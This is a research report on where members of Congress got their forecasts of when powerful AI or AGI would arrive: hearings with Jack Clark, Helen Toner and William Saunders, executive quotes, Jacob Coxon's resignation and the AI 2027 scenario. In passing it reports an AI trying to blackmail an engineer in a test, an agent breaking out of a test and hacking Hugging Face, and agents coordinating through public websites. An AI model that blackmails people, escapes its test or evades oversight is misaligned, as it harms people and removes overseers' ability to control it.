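| LaHood | "Extremely powerful systems are going to be built" | "18 months or so" | About December 2026 |
| Moulton | "Very powerful systems are going to get built" | "Single-digit years" | Any time up to 2034 |
| Tokuda | A conversation about what truly powerful systems were doing to society | "3 or 4 years or so" | 2028 or 2029 |
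| Khanna | Powerful AI "arrives" | End of 2026 or early 2027 | The same |

These versions are more or less consistent. Eighteen months is a single-digit number of years, so if what Clark told Darin LaHood was true, so was what he told Seth Moulton a few minutes later. But the answer to Moulton was much less informative, since it also allowed for a system that appeared in 2033, years later than Clark had told LaHood.

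Clark's answer to Jill Tokuda is harder to reconcile with the rest. He told her that if Anthropic was right, "in several years," and truly powerful systems got built, people would need to take a fresh look at the changes those systems were causing. The sentence is muddled in the transcript. He may have meant that the systems would take several years to build, which would contradict his own date. Or he may have meant that they would exist by early 2027 and take a year or two more to change society noticeably. The second reading seems likelier, because he repeated the original date to Ro Khanna soon afterward.

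The bigger change was in how certain Clark sounded. "Could be buildable" is a claim about what is possible, which would hold even if nobody built the technology or a power shortage delayed it, while "are going to be built" is a prediction. By the time he reached Khanna, Clark was summarizing his earlier testimony as "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027," without the "could." Leach found that senators removed hedges from what witnesses told them, but here Clark removed his own before the hearing ended. Two members could therefore have quoted him accurately and still disagreed about how confident he was.

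Some members had heard from Clark before the hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi mentioned something Clark had told members "in a previous meeting," and Dunn greeted Clark by his first name and brought up a recent issue of his newsletter. If either member expected powerful AI by 2027, he could have gotten the idea before Clark testified.

### The "San Francisco consensus"

Mark Beall, who testified alongside Clark, told the committee that nobody knew when capabilities like AGI might arrive. But he said people were now talking about a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced capabilities "may be here sooner than anyone is prepared for."

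Beall didn't say who belonged to this consensus, and his version of it has no date. The phrase links short timelines to San Francisco, where several of the leading AI companies are based. That can make the belief sound authoritative, because these are the people building the technology, or parochial, because they mostly talk to each other. In April, Schmidt had also passed on a view held in the industry without quite vouching for it, using the phrases "some people think" and "as an industry." Clark instead said "I believe" and "we expect."

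Industry estimates also varied more than the word "consensus" suggests. Schmidt said the industry believed superintelligence could come within a decade, while Clark expected his "country of geniuses" in about a year and a half. Someone who heard only that "the people building it think it's close" would not know that the estimates ran from 2026 to 2035.

Another witness on June 25, Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, said it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how the competition over AI would develop or how people would adopt the technology. He spoke first, before Clark said when powerful AI would arrive, and no member asked the two to respond to each other.

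### What Clark used the date for

Clark mostly brought up his date to explain why Congress should act soon, so it is worth looking at what he wanted done.

Clark used his forecast to argue to LaHood for a federal framework based on transparency and on making AI companies safer and more secure. He reasoned that powerful systems were coming soon and might bring an accident or misuse. If that happened before Congress had a framework in place, he said, "extreme overregulation" would follow and could damage the industry. He told Moulton that if Congress couldn't agree on a framework, the states should keep the option to act. The proposed ban on state AI laws would have lasted ten years, and Clark thought powerful AI would take roughly two years to build. Of the members, Moulton, who already opposed taking all power away from the states, welcomed the argument most openly.

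Khanna asked Clark whether the law should require outside verification for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark said it was too early to decide that before tests existed, then used his forecast to argue for agreed national security tests within a year. Neither man pointed out that if the tests were ready by June 2026, Congress would have only six to nine months to decide whether to make them compulsory, and to write and pass a law, before powerful AI arrived on Clark's schedule.

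Clark was similarly unhurried about jobs. Khanna, worried about unemployment among young graduates, asked what Congress should do. Clark recommended collecting more data from AI companies on how people used their systems. When Khanna asked for other ideas, Clark said the data had to come first. That advice is reasonable if AI will change the job market slowly, but it seems inconsistent with a forecast of a country of geniuses by early 2027. Anthropic had a commercial stake in several of these questions, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

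Clark was most specific about electricity. He told Ritchie Torres that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027. He told Nathaniel Moran that the country should work backward from that goal, which he described this time as new capacity for the most advanced AI. Clark's figure is well above the 29 additional gigawatts that Schmidt said in April all data centers would need by 2027, but the two men may have been counting different things. At Schmidt's figure of one gigawatt per nuclear plant, Clark was asking for the output of 50 plants in about two years.

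Members responded more readily to what Clark said about energy than to anything he said about when powerful AI would arrive. When Moran asked what was the most important thing the country wasn't doing, Clark said power. Moran agreed and mentioned that he had met energy companies that morning. Torres was already arguing that the budget bill would hurt AI by repealing tax credits for clean energy, and he wanted Clark's support, but Clark wouldn't comment on particular sources of power.

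Clark did tell Torres that without energy "we lose this race," but he never said whether his forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 depended on getting the 50 gigawatts, and nobody on the committee asked. He used both "could be buildable," which allows for that condition, and "arrives," which doesn't.

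## Which executives' forecasts did members repeat from the press and private talks?

Members of Congress who repeated an AI executive's forecast by name mostly got it from outside the hearing room. Nancy Mace quoted Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, on the "singularity". Eli Crane and Bernie Sanders quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on jobs. Brad Sherman's office credited Sam Altman with predicting that AI would surpass people within a few years, though the office may not have done so until 2026. Only Musk's forecast included a calendar year, and another member attributed that year to the wrong person within about ten minutes.

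### Musk's 2026

At the September 17 hearing, Mace told the witness Samuel Hammond that Musk had said "as early as 2026, we would have singularity, basically." She didn't say where she had heard this. Five days earlier, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025) had reported Musk's prediction on the *All-In* podcast that AI could be smarter than any individual human by 2026, and possibly smarter than all humans combined by 2030.

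If that was her source, Mace kept the year but changed the milestone. An AI could be smarter than any one person and still need a large human staff to build its successor. In one of the senses Hammond explained to her, the singularity is the point when AIs can build their own successors. Musk's 2030 milestone sounds closer to that than his 2026 one. But Mace's "basically" suggests she knew she was paraphrasing, and Musk may have used the word "singularity" about 2026 on another occasion.

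Musk had also given an earlier date for the same milestone. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year," meaning the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that it might happen by the end of 2026 and would "definitely" happen by the end of 2027 (Business Today, 2026, *AI smarter than any human is coming by next year*). The wait he thought likely had shrunk from about 21 months to 11, but his firm deadline was almost two years away. Anyone who knew the 2024 date had some reason to discount the 2026 one, but nobody at Mace's hearing mentioned it.

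Democrats on the same committee had tried to subpoena Musk that June, during the hearing on AI in government chaired by Mace, but Republicans blocked the motion, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. The Democrats wanted to ask about his work for the Trump administration and what his team had done with Americans' personal data, so his forecasts might not have come up anyway.

### "A thousand days or 2,000 days"

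Hammond told Mace that 2026 was "a pretty aggressive expectation." Mace replied with another forecast, "a thousand days or 2,000 days," which she said came from people in tech she had talked to. She then asked what it would take to reach the point "where AI is creating its own AI," so the forecast was presumably for when that would happen.

A thousand days from the hearing would be June 2028, and 2,000 days would be March 2031. Mace didn't say whether one person had given her that range or several people had disagreed. She also didn't say when she had talked to them or what they did, so they could have been executives, investors or engineers.

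Mace was the only member at the June 25 or September 17 hearing who said that a date for advanced AI had come from a private conversation. Her remark is therefore rare direct evidence that such conversations included timelines, but nobody can trace the date further without knowing who she talked to.

### How Hammond got the credit for 2026

When John McGuire's turn came to question the witnesses, he told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026." Hammond had just called 2026 aggressive and said he leaned toward 2029.

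The mistake is understandable because McGuire had heard Hammond mention 2026 twice. In his opening statement, Hammond cited Jack Clark's testimony to another House committee that transformative AI could arrive "as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027." He also mentioned 2026 when he doubted Musk's date. No member asked him about Clark's forecast.

Hammond didn't correct McGuire, perhaps because McGuire went straight on to the other two witnesses. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said she was "a little less optimistic" and thought it would take longer. Kinsey Fabrizio, who runs the Consumer Technology Association, agreed. All three witnesses thought 2026 was too early for the singularity. But anyone who read only that exchange in the House Oversight Committee transcript would think Hammond expected it that year, when the date came from an executive whom nobody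 in the room represented.

### Sherman and Altman

*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a web page from Sherman's office about the bill of that name, credits "Sam Altman and others" with predicting that AI will "surpass human intelligence within a few years." The bill would fund research on detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems.

The page has no date, but it describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence, as a recent best-seller. The book came out in September 2025, so the page must have been written after that, possibly in 2026. This makes it weak evidence of what Sherman expected in 2025.

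Altman had said something similar that September in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there weren't "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do." The headline presented this as a prediction that AI would "surpass human intelligence by 2030", which is a different claim. Chess programs have done things that people can't since the 1990s, although Altman presumably meant more than that.

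The wording on Sherman's page is closer to the headline than to what Altman said. But "surpass human intelligence" is a common phrase, so the similarity doesn't show that anyone in Sherman's office read the article. The office also says it developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, so the line could have come from him.

However the forecast reached the office, it lost its specific year. "Within a few years" is vague, and "and others" could include people who disagree about timing. Fortune compared Altman's forecast with two earlier ones. Musk expected AI to surpass the smartest human by the next year, and Amodei expected it to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027. If the interview was the source, the office named the most cautious of the three. But Altman also told Die Welt that within "another couple of years" AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries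 that people couldn't make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. A reader could therefore take either 2027 or 2030 from the same interview.

In the remark that the LessWrong survey quoted, Sherman himself had expected to see a new species more intelligent than people "in our lifetime". His website credits the much shorter forecast to Altman.

The page also shows a politician trusting executives selectively. It accuses the industry of spending heavily "to convince us that AI is benign" and of doing very little about catastrophic risks, yet it accepts the industry's account of how fast AI is improving and uses it to argue for government research. This is somewhat reasonable, since admitting that your product may soon outthink people could hurt business, though it could also help because investors pay for that prospect.

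### Amodei's forecast about jobs

The executive's forecast that members repeated most often was about jobs, not AGI. In late May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Crane read a version of the warning aloud at the full Oversight Committee's June 5 hearing and named Amodei as the source. Around the same time, Sanders put out a statement about it, which Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quoted. He returned to it late in the year in a Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. Jill Tokuda used what look like the same numbers on June 25.

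| When | Member | What would happen | Period | Who got the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Crane | AI "could wipe out" half of entry-level white-collar jobs and "spike unemployment 10 to 20 percent" | 1 to 5 years | Amodei |
| Early June | Sanders | AI "could wipe out HALF" of those jobs | 5 years | "The CEO of Anthropic" |
| June 25 | Tokuda | "Potential" loss of 10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs | None | Representative Brown |
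| September 17 | Crane | Half of those jobs "are going to be gone" | 1 to 5 years | "One of the AI titans" |
| Late 2025 | Sanders | AI "could lead to the loss of half" of those jobs | None | Amodei |

We can trace Crane's second version of the forecast only because of his first. In September he recalled that at a hearing a couple of months earlier "we brought in an article," which must mean the June 5 hearing, so the unnamed titan was almost certainly Amodei. After three and a half months, Crane had dropped the name and changed "could" to "are going to be", but he still had the period right. Sanders kept the name and the "could" but left out the five years.

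Tokuda's version is the most garbled. Amodei's 10 to 20 percent was an unemployment rate, but Tokuda presented it as the share of white-collar jobs that might disappear. She also said that Brown, who sits on both committees, had brought up the loss. Brown had asked about jobs at risk earlier in the hearing but hadn't given a figure. In the same sentence, Tokuda credited Amodei with a different idea, a "token tax" that would give the government a small share of the revenue from language models.

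Crane had sources besides Amodei. In June he also quoted Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, from Axios, listed layoffs at IBM, McKinsey, Dell and Intel, and said he had asked an AI which careers it would replace first. He added that "other experts" put "that number" closer to 50 percent in five years. He may have meant the share of entry-level jobs lost, which would match Amodei's forecast of half, or the unemployment rate, which would be about twice its Great Depression peak.

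One witness, Bhavin Shah, the head of the AI company Moveworks, questioned the forecast. He told Crane that some of his fellow chief executives made claims to grab headlines and that he hadn't seen "Dario's math behind all of this," though he agreed that computers would take over low-paying entry-level work. Earlier in the hearing, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had asked all five witnesses whether they could predict the future of AI in one, five or ten years, and all said no. She was arguing against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but their answer also applied to forecasts about jobs in 2030.

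None of these statements is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since companies can cut jobs with systems well short of AGI. AGI might also exist for several years before most companies work out how to use it.

Still, listeners could easily have confused Amodei's jobs forecast with a forecast of AGI. Crane brought it up at a September hearing that Mace had opened by talking about AGI. When Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked at the same hearing whether AI would create more jobs than it displaced, Turner Lee answered that AGI would take over more of people's jobs if it came quickly. In his op-ed, Sanders moves from Amodei's warning about jobs to the fear that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet. But he treats these as separate questions, and for the second he relies on Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, who had told him it was "only a matter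 of time" before AI became smarter than people. Neither Crane nor Sanders said that losing half of entry-level jobs would mean AGI had arrived.

Amodei also had a forecast much closer to AGI, the one for 2027 that Fortune mentioned, but Crane and Sanders didn't use it in any of these statements. The most likely reason is that lost jobs matter to voters whether or not they believe in AGI, and Crane introduced the subject in June as one of his major concerns as a representative. If so, the members picked the part of Amodei's outlook that fit a worry they already had, much as Brett Guthrie picked energy and China from Eric Schmidt's.

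### Bunkers and diaries

At the June 25 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi drew on a press report and a private meeting, but gave no date for AGI from either. He cited a report that OpenAI's "chief scientists" had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI," which implies that OpenAI will build AGI. Krishnamoorthi said the report had come out the month before but didn't say when the remark was made.

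Mark Beall, one of the witnesses, repeated the story a few minutes later and, like some members, changed what he passed on. He said that "the architects of these systems are purchasing remote bunkers," but the story had been about one company that wanted to build a bunker.

The private meeting came up when Krishnamoorthi questioned Clark about what Anthropic's model Claude could infer. Krishnamoorthi said Clark had told "us" in a previous meeting about giving Claude his diary entries from after his child's birth and asking it what he wasn't saying. Clark confirmed that Claude could sometimes make such predictions accurately. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party transcript shows that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had met Krishnamoorthi and at least one other person before testifying. It doesn't show when they met or whether Clark said anything about 2026 or 2027. He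 gave that forecast freely in public, so he could well have given it in private too, but Krishnamoorthi repeated the diary story instead.

Neal Dunn told Clark it was "good to see you again" and asked him about an experiment in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Dunn finished his questions on June 25 by asking the witnesses to "keep talking to us because we need the input from experts like you." Transformer reported that the Washington AI Network held a gala in early June honoring Ted Lieu and two other members of Congress, and that Schmidt held an AI expo in Washington the same week. It reported no forecasts from either event.

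## What did former insiders of AI companies tell Congress?

Former insiders told Congress that some people building AI expected AGI within about three years. The clearest testimony came in September 2024, from Helen Toner and William Saunders. When Toner testified again in 2025, she relied on public forecasts by chief executives. The two senators who led the 2024 hearing don't appear to have later attributed an AGI timeline to either witness. Members responded far more openly when a researcher named Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, although several had made up their minds before he spoke.

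### The September 2024 hearing

On September 17, 2024, Senator Blumenthal chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on "Insiders' Perspectives", with Senator Hawley as the senior Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses. Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. Toner had served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023 while working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University.

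Hawley said he valued these witnesses because the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they said.

Helen Toner told senators (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024) that insiders and the public disagreed most about AGI, which she defined as AI "roughly as smart as a human." She wrote that many scientists and engineers at the leading companies thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take as little as one to three. Of her own view, she wrote, "I do not know how long we have to prepare." She added that nobody had an agreed way to measure how fast AI was approaching AGI.

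*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years," which would be September 2027. Saunders used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. His main evidence was o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He said it could win a gold medal at an international computer science contest he had spent years training for as a teenager, and that OpenAI's previous systems would have failed to qualify. He also said that "significant gaps" remained.

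### Blumenthal's "one to three years"

In his opening statement, before any witness had spoken, Blumenthal said that AGI within 10 or 20 years was "very far from science fiction" and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction, in fact, before this committee." The quotations come from Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), a lightly edited record of the hearing.

Toner's written testimony contains both of those ranges and the comparison with science fiction, and witnesses submit their testimony in advance. She was almost certainly his source, although he didn't name her. This is an attributed date, and one of the few cases where a member's figures match a document the member had good reason to have just read.

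Blumenthal also made the forecast sound firmer. Toner had given one to three years as the shortest estimate, which only some insiders held. His phrase "the latest prediction" suggests that the experts had shortened their estimate from 10 or 20 years to three, which Toner never claimed.

He had probably encountered short timelines before he read Toner's testimony. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-108* lists him and Hawley as present at a 2023 hearing where Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified. His "couple of years away" remark, which Leach quoted, also dates from 2023 or 2024. So the insiders may have given him a more recent estimate for something he already believed.

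### The question at the end

Hawley asked Toner whether Sam Altman had misled OpenAI's board about safety procedures, and whether the company was doing enough to protect the public. She replied that it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses." She said she had serious concerns if OpenAI's "most aggressive predictions" were right, but that they might well be wrong. Hawley was short of time and moved on to China without asking about dates or what those predictions were.

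The other senators asked about privacy, journalists' pay, election deepfakes and whether the government could hire enough experts. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, came closest to the subject when she asked Toner whether AI that acts without human help was related to AGI. Toner said it was closely related and that engineers were optimistic about it, but neither mentioned a year.

Blumenthal spent most of his time on safety teams, whistleblowers and AI-generated sexual images of children. Just before closing the hearing, he asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people, which he called "the 64 billion question," and told them they didn't have to answer.

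Saunders still answered that, when he had thought about it, he saw at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, though he thought it would probably take longer. He said many people inside OpenAI talked about similar things. His estimate is more useful than the word "plausible" in his opening statement, which could mean almost any probability. But the estimate was for a different event. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, a risk he had also raised, could be catastrophically dangerous and still be bad at most jobs.

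Mitchell questioned the premise, saying she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She thought developers should build systems for specific tasks. Harris said the date might not matter much to senators, because AGI and present-day abuses called for the same laws on liability, licensing and labeling. Toner didn't respond.

Blumenthal agreed with Harris that the date "isn't that important," since AI was already causing harm. But he also said he wouldn't believe anyone who told him not to worry for five or ten years, because being wrong would be so disastrous. That is a reason to prepare for a short timeline whether or not it's likely, so a senator who reasons this way can sound as though he expects AGI soon without having a view on when it will arrive.

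### Toner's second date

Toner gave Congress a shorter timeline in 2025, when she testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee about AI companies' trade secrets. In her statement, which CSET published, she said the companies' chief executives claimed they would probably reach AGI "within the next 2-5 years," or between 2027 and 2030. She now defined AGI as AI "as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields." This seems a higher bar than the earlier "roughly as smart as a human," so the later forecast was for more capable AI in less time.

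A note to her statement quoted three executives:

| Executive | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027, most likely |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI | "During this president's term", so by January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | "Probably three to five years away" |

"2-5 years" is a fair summary, but the forecasts differ. Amodei's could have come true in under two years, and it described more capable AI than Toner's definition requires. Altman and Hassabis both used the term AGI but may have meant different things by it.

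Members who heard from Toner in 2025 were therefore mostly hearing the executives' forecasts through her. She said top researchers "both inside and outside of these companies" shared the view, but the note quoted only the executives. She also said their timelines might be "overly optimistic". Her two recommendations, protecting the companies' secrets and monitoring what they were building, didn't depend on those timelines.

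The same forecast may still have been more persuasive coming from Toner, who had sat on the board that briefly removed Altman in 2023 and was unlikely to be seen as promoting his company. A member who dismissed Altman's dates as marketing might have taken "2-5 years" seriously from her without noticing that it came partly from him.

### How independent were the insiders?

Saunders was more independent than Toner was in 2025, because he gave his own estimate and had resigned seven months before the hearing. He told senators that OpenAI had threatened to take departing employees' equity unless they agreed not to criticize the company. But he cited a public announcement as his evidence for fast progress and said his former colleagues talked the same way, so he could have picked up his timeline at OpenAI, as Altman did.

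Their testimony weakens the explanation that executives gave short timelines only to raise money. People with no product to sell, some of whom had a grievance against the company, reported similar beliefs among the staff. The beliefs were probably sincere, but that doesn't make them correct, since colleagues can share a mistake.

Congress also didn't hear from a random sample of former employees. Someone who leaves an AI company believing that AGI is close and dangerous has a stronger reason to testify than someone who thinks it's fifty years away. Mitchell, who had as good a claim to be an insider as Saunders, was an exception because she doubted that AGI was even a sensible goal.

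We found no former employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind who testified to Congress about AGI timelines in 2025, though committees held many hearings that year and we may have missed one. Eric Schmidt came closest among the witnesses already discussed who gave dates, but he had been Google's chief executive, not a researcher who left over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published his forecast in a scenario, *AI 2027*.

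### What Blumenthal and Hawley did next

Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley seems to have publicly attributed a date for AGI to Saunders or Toner after the hearing. The senators' 2025 bill on advanced AI, S. 2938, contains no forecast that could have come from either witness. The witnesses didn't inspire the senators' broader framework for AI regulation either, since a draft existed before the hearing began. Saunders endorsed its proposals for independent oversight and transparency.

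Two years later, both senators were questioning OpenAI about incidents rather than predictions. In September 2026, Hawley wrote to the company about an AI agent that had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted him calling OpenAI's conduct "reckless." According to Reuters reporter Rozen, Blumenthal asked Altman about reports that the company's agents had used public websites to coordinate.

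Senator Bernie Sanders, who wasn't on the subcommittee, did name Toner. In a spring 2026 speech posted on Dailymotion, he quoted her as saying in the Senate "just a few days ago" that AI companies were "deadly serious" about building machines that outperform humans at everything. He introduced her as a former OpenAI board member, so her background was part of why he cited her. But he used her statement to show that the companies were serious and that AI was dangerous, and the passage doesn't say when such machines might arrive. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reported that he complained, at what appears to have been the same event, that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. If he knew about the 2024 hearing, he evidently didn't consider it a serious discussion.

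### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months there. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Axios reproduced the post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon was describing other people's belief that human extinction could happen, not giving a date for AGI. An AI that could kill everyone would presumably have to be very capable, but he didn't say how capable or when it would exist.

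Two of his former colleagues supported him but gave different timeframes. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety there, said it could happen "in the next few years." Reporters were also imprecise about these timeframes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described insiders warning of the end of humanity "this decade", while *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) gave the timeframe as "in the next decade."

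Coxon could also answer Hawley's earlier objection about money. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested and had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

Solender reported that within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Rozen found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely pushed hard on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. But one senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Later that month, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some Republicans saw the warnings as a money grab. That charge fits the companies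 better than the man who issued this warning, because he had just given up his shares.

Many of the members who spoke up had already taken a position:

| Member | Response to Coxon's warning | Before the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Had announced the ban on September 3 |
| Greg Casar, Texas Democrat | Called it "an emergency" and demanded hearings | Had joined Sanders's effort the week before |
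| Ted Lieu | Promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems | Had already introduced the bill with Moran |
| Nathaniel Moran | Wrote that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI" | Had said in June 2025 that AI would "soon" do its own research |
| Ted Cruz | Called the risks "dangerous and frightening" | Was already working on an AI safety bill |

The date of Sanders's announcement comes from Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and Casar's comments come from Common Dreams. Cruz was writing his bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while." Gold wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that the warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. It may well have helped these bills advance, but it can't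 have been the original reason for them.

Congress was also slow to question Coxon himself. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named three speakers for the September 16 session, and he wasn't among them. He was due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

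### Why Coxon was easier to see

Saunders gave senators a probability, a period and a reason under oath, but his forecast got only a brief discussion at the end of a hearing, while dozens of members responded to Coxon, who gave no probability. The main difference was probably the size of the audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put Coxon's post at more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar May 2024 post by Jan Leike, Saunders's former manager at OpenAI. Lichtenberg pointed to public anger over data centers and Hubinger's endorsement as reasons for the difference in views, and cautioned that a claim's reach doesn't make it more credible.

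If one insider's public warning had driven members' expectations in 2025, members would probably have named that person, as they named Coxon. They named no insider in this way, which is evidence against a single dramatic source. It is much weaker evidence against quieter influence. Blumenthal used Toner's figures without naming her, and we can see the match only because her testimony is public. If she had given him the same figures in his office, we would have no public record to compare with his statements.

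The source of a member's expectations can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with Cruz. On September 9, a host of *The View* asked him what Congress would do about the danger Coxon had described. Cruz instead said Elon Musk had told him that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, as TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) also reported. According to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him*, the conversation took place in March 2025 on Cruz's podcast, and Musk put the danger five to ten years away, which would be between 2030 and 2035. Two months after the interview, Cruz opened the Senate hearing with Altman without giving a date for such a danger.

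## Did AI 2027 and other published scenarios reach members?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how an AI company might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Some congressional aides took part in exercises based on the scenario, but we found no member of Congress who cited it in 2025. Our search was brief, and roughly a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, so a member may well have read or mentioned it.

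### The story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led AI 2027 and wrote its content with Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. They published it on April 3, 2025, six days before Eric Schmidt testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

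The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but bungle many other tasks. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, because each improvement helps produce the next.

| When in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Code well under careful management | 1.5 times |
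| January 2027 | Nearly match the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Code better than any human | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any human | About 50 times |

AI 2027 centers on how much AI speeds up research between March and September 2027. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast because coding is just one part of research and the AI still has poor judgment about which experiments to run. By September, the AI has better judgment than people do, and the main limit is the computing power available for experiments. OpenBrain then makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

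*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AI with the wrong goals could move against humans as early as 2030.

Congress has almost no part in AI 2027. When the fictional company OpenBrain builds a dangerous new model in early 2027, the 50 government officials who know its full abilities all work for the White House or four executive agencies. A note explains that Congress is "too slow, too divided" and "too out of the loop" to stop the company. A member who read this could have taken it as an insult or as a reason to act.

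AI 2027 uses Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe what OpenBrain has in June 2027. That is a few months later than the date Jack Clark gave the House, so members heard a shorter timeline from an AI executive than they would have found in the scenario.

### What the year in the title meant

AI 2027 has AGI arriving in 2027 because its writers thought that was the single most likely year, but they expected AGI would probably take longer. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 5 percent chance, 2027 a 20 percent chance and every later year less than 20. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75 percent chance that AGI comes later or never.

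Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he saw a 50 percent chance of it, had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing AI 2027. Alexander said they kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change." Lifland's median was 2031. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings", saying they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built.

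*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo runs, gives both men's median forecasts over several years for when AGI will arrive. They use a demanding definition of AGI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
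|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians earlier by about a year and a half.

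The AI 2027 authors' forecasts were moving later in the same months of 2025 that members were starting to discuss AGI. An aide who read the scenario in April and wrote "2027" into a speech that November would have given a date three years earlier than the lead author's own forecast by then. Some newspapers later compared the 2027 in the title with the new medians, as though the authors had once been confident of that year, which made the change look bigger than it was.

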